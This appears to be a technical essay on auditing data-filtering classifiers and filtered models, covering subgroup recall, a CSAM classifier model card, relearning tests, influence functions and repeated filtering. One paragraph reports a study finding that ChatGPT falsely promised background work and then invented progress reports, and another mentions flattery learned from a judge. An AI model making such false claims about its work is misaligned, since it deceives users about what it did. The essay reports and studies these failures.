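Random samples and second labelers can both miss a labeler's blind spot, so developers also need to test the kinds of text where they suspect one. For a weapons filter, they might test recall in five languages, four formats (papers, forum posts, code and transcripts) and six subtopics. By the rule of three, a labeler that catches all 60 test items in a group probably misses at most 5% of that kind of text. Testing each language, format and subtopic separately would take 15 groups of 60, or 900 items. Testing every combination would take 120 groups, or 7,200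 items, but only that would reliably reveal a problem specific to, say, Portuguese forum posts on one subtopic.

Someone will have to write the test items for rare combinations. This is risky. Anthropic found that the labeler that did best on synthetic documents made a worse filter, so each group should include some real text where possible.

Written items are better suited to testing the effect of a single word. Information for developers about OpenAI's moderation model describes template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which are hateful when the subject is a demographic group and harmless when it is a random object such as a black blanket. OpenAI used the templates for training. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. An auditor can use similar templates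 as a test, for instance by inserting different groups into the same harmless sentence and comparing the scores. Any difference must come from the name of the group. The auditor needs new templates, though, because a model may have memorized the old ones.

Developers should measure misses and false alarms separately for each group of people. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers for sexual and other unsuitable images and found that they wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men, even when the pictures showed everyday activities. OpenAI's account of its DALL·E 2 filter relied on keyword counts and did not include this comparison.

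A group with few false alarms may still be poorly served. If a classifier gives consistently lower harm scores to pictures of one group, it will wrongly flag fewer harmless pictures of them but also miss more of the harmful ones. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the classifier favored this group.

### What OpenAI disclosed about one classifier

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (November 16, 2026) shows how much a developer can disclose even when outsiders cannot see the data. The classifier detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and OpenAI offers it free to vetted organizations. OpenAI trained and tested it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit with restricted access to data from past cases.

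The most important figures are those broken down by group. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of target images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often.

Overall recall would have hidden this gap. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of the test set and recall on the rest was 87%, overall recall would be 84%. The size of the gap is less certain when the group has fewer images. With 100 images, the margin of error on the group's 61.3% recall would be nearly ten percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be three. Even the larger margin would leave a substantial gap. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance,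 so the tags can't show which visual features cause the misses.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for a classifier of its kind. ROOST has an interest in the classifier because it built it into its own free moderation software. According to ROOST, the card gives results for photographs and AI-generated images and for different ages and sexes, and reports weaker performance on the youngest children. It also states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. Earlier that year, Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* complained that people choosing such tools usually couldn't get this kind of information.

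OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about as many targets. Precision would then be about 1.9 times as high, which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to be targets. This kind of test is valuable because precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real uploads. But the test doesn't count targets that both tools missed, so it shows only that the new classifier's recall was about as good as the old tool's.

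One early user, fal, which hosts image-generating models, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown material. Checking flagged images measures precision, and this check covered only the high-confidence flags.

Few developers publish anything comparable about the labelers that filter their training data. Most of what OpenAI reported here would be just as useful for a weapons-knowledge filter. Revealing that a filter is weaker in some languages seems less sensitive than revealing which terms it searches for, but it could still help an attacker decide where to look. A developer might reasonably share the most detailed results only with outside auditors for that reason.

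### Testing the trained model

The clearest evidence of how a labeler's mistakes affected a model comes from comparing models that differ only in the intervention. Even a complete list of the mistakes doesn't show their effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, repeating a little of the filtered data to make up the difference. They also released the models for other researchers to study. A third model, trained after removing the same number of documents at random, would help separate the effect of losing particular documents from the effect of losing data in general. Where possible, developers should train each version more than once, since two runs on identical data can easily differ by a point on a benchmark.

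Training a large model twice, with and without the filter, is expensive, so most comparisons will use small models. These comparisons can show which subjects the model knows less about because of the filter, but a larger model might learn more from the material the filter failed to remove.

Developers should check for damage to harmless knowledge close to the target, where false alarms are most likely. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU for this purpose. They used 53 of its 57 subjects to measure general knowledge, and high-school and college biology to measure harmless knowledge close to the target. They left out the other two subjects, one of which was virology, because these overlap with WMDP. A test of graduate-level biology would also be useful, because Anthropic's classifiers for screening conversations raised far more false alarms on graduate-level science.

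Developers checking whether the model retains target knowledge need questions from people who haven't seen the labeler's training data. They should also ask in several ways, because a plain question may not bring out everything the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in the prompt, and also searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would make it answer correctly. The activation changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests, so a high score after such changes isn't proof of hidden knowledge.

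Developers can also test how quickly the model relearns. They fine-tune it on target text and measure how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model. A little training usually restores knowledge that was only suppressed, as it did for the model that had unlearned biology in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. The test takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch. Each attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

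Developers who fine-tune only on papers from the forget set learn nothing about subjects outside it. To check a subject they think the labeler missed, they could fine-tune on a few papers about it. If the filtered model starts out as good as the unfiltered one, or catches up almost immediately, it probably learned the subject from documents that got past the filter, though it may also have learned enough from neighboring subjects.

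Some failures appear only when people use the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more frustrated or upset, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it promised to keep working in the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress reports.

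This signal is useful because it comes from users and not from the labeler that shaped the training. But it only doubles the rate at which reviewers find violations. If 1% of all conversations contained a violation, reviewers would find about 20 in every 1,000 selected conversations instead of 10. The signal will also tend to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, which a model may well have learned if the judge it was trained against scored flattery highly.

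### Tracing a surviving ability to documents

When a filtered model can still answer a target question, developers will want to know where it learned the answer. In Anthropic's experiment, either documents the filter missed or harmless science could explain the filtered model's remaining performance on WMDP. Influence functions can help distinguish these explanations. They estimate, without retraining, how a model would have changed if a particular document hadn't been in its training data.

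Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the model's loss on a training document *z*, and *g*(test) the gradient of its loss on the answer to the test question. *H* is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction, and *n* is the number of training documents. If *z* had been absent, the loss on the answer would have risen by about

(1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

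The result is large when learning from the document changed the model in ways that also made the correct answer more likely. Dividing by *H* accounts for the rest of the training data. If many other documents also constrain a parameter, removing one document has little effect on it.

A model with one parameter shows the idea and its limits. Suppose the model guesses one number and training minimizes half its average squared error on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Its best guess is the average, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the second derivative is 1, so the estimated effect of removing the 9 is to change the guess by −4/3, to about 3.7. Retraining without the 9 gives 3. The approximation is more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

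*H* has as many rows and columns as the language model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. They also can't easily calculate gradients for several hundred million documents for every question, so they might first use a search engine to pick out documents that seem relevant. This reduces the computation, but the method then can't trace an answer to a document that the search didn't return.

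People then read the highest-scoring documents. If these are target documents that the labeler missed, developers can add them to its training data. If they are textbook chapters on genetics, the labeler may have been right, and the test question may be answerable from harmless biology. In that case, removing more documents would mean losing the harmless subject too.

The scores are estimates, so an important finding is worth checking. Developers can train a small model without the suspected documents and see whether the ability disappears. The ability may remain, because a well-known fact can appear in thousands of documents, and removing the hundred highest-scoring ones would change little. Influence functions work best when single documents contain recognizable information. Gradient-based methods were unreliable for the number sequences that made models prefer owls.

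### Filtering and retraining in rounds

An audit often ends with a better labeler, which could be used to filter the data again. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes automating this repeated filtering. Developers train a model on the corpus, have it remove documents that violate a written constitution, train a new model on what is left, and repeat. Meta has reportedly already done something similar, using Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3.

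If each round removes a share *p* of the remaining target documents, a share (1 − *p*)^*n* is left after *n* rounds. Young ran no experiments, and the formula depends on every remaining document having the same chance of removal. The table compares this case, with *p* = 80%, with one in which a fifth of the targets are in a blind spot that no round detects:

| Rounds | Targets left, no blind spot | Targets left, with a blind spot |
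|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 21% |

Even the middle column is optimistic. A labeler that makes the same decisions twice removes nothing in the second round, because every remaining document has already passed. Any further gains must come from differences between successive models. Young allows for diminishing returns and argues that removing 80% in the first round and half the rest in the second would still remove 90% in total.

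Young also proves that the process eventually stops at a "self-consistent" corpus, in which the model trained on it approves of every document. Self-consistency is weak evidence of quality, because a labeler that never flags anything makes the original corpus self-consistent at once. Young acknowledges that the proof guarantees only consistency and that flaws in the constitution carry over to the result.

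Young also claims that the share of useful text lost to filtering is at most the share of harmful documents removed, multiplied by the share of useful documents that are also harmful. This bound ignores false alarms. A filter that removed only harmless, useful documents would remove no harmful ones, so the bound would be zero despite the useful text lost.

Later models could be better or worse labelers. The best evidence suggests they would be worse, at least for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more heavily filtered data were worse at recognizing it. If the same happened here, recall would fall from round to round. Young suggests instead that a model trained on clean text might notice harmful text because it looks unusual.

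Treating unusual text as suspicious could also entrench bias. Suppose the first round wrongly removes 5% of ordinary pages and 30% of pages in a minority dialect. The next model is trained on less of the dialect, so it rates the dialect as more unusual and may flag it more readily. Even if the removal rates stayed the same, three rounds would leave 86% of the ordinary pages but only 34% of the dialect pages. The self-consistency test wouldn't detect this because it covers only the documents that remain.

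Young's strongest argument is that people can read a corpus more easily than they can interpret a model's parameters, so they could check the final corpus by sampling it. The rule of three applies to that sample too. Reviewers should also read a sample of the removed documents to find false alarms, and pay particular attention to documents on which successive models disagree. If one model gives a document a harm score of 0.4 and the next gives it 0.6, the definition of harm may have drifted even though the constitution hasn't changed. Young also warns about documents that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination, which no such reading would find. More rounds could make this problem worse by removing everything obviously dangerous and leaving the combinations.

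Repeated filtering is most likely to correct mistakes when each round adds information from outside the loop. OpenAI's image classifiers improved over several rounds because people labeled new images each time. A developer who automates the process can at least keep a fixed set of human-labeled documents that no model in the loop trains on, and after every round measure recall and false alarms on it by language, dialect and subject. If false alarms in one dialect rise while the overall figures improve, the filter is entrenching a bias. The developer can still restore the removed pages before training the next model.
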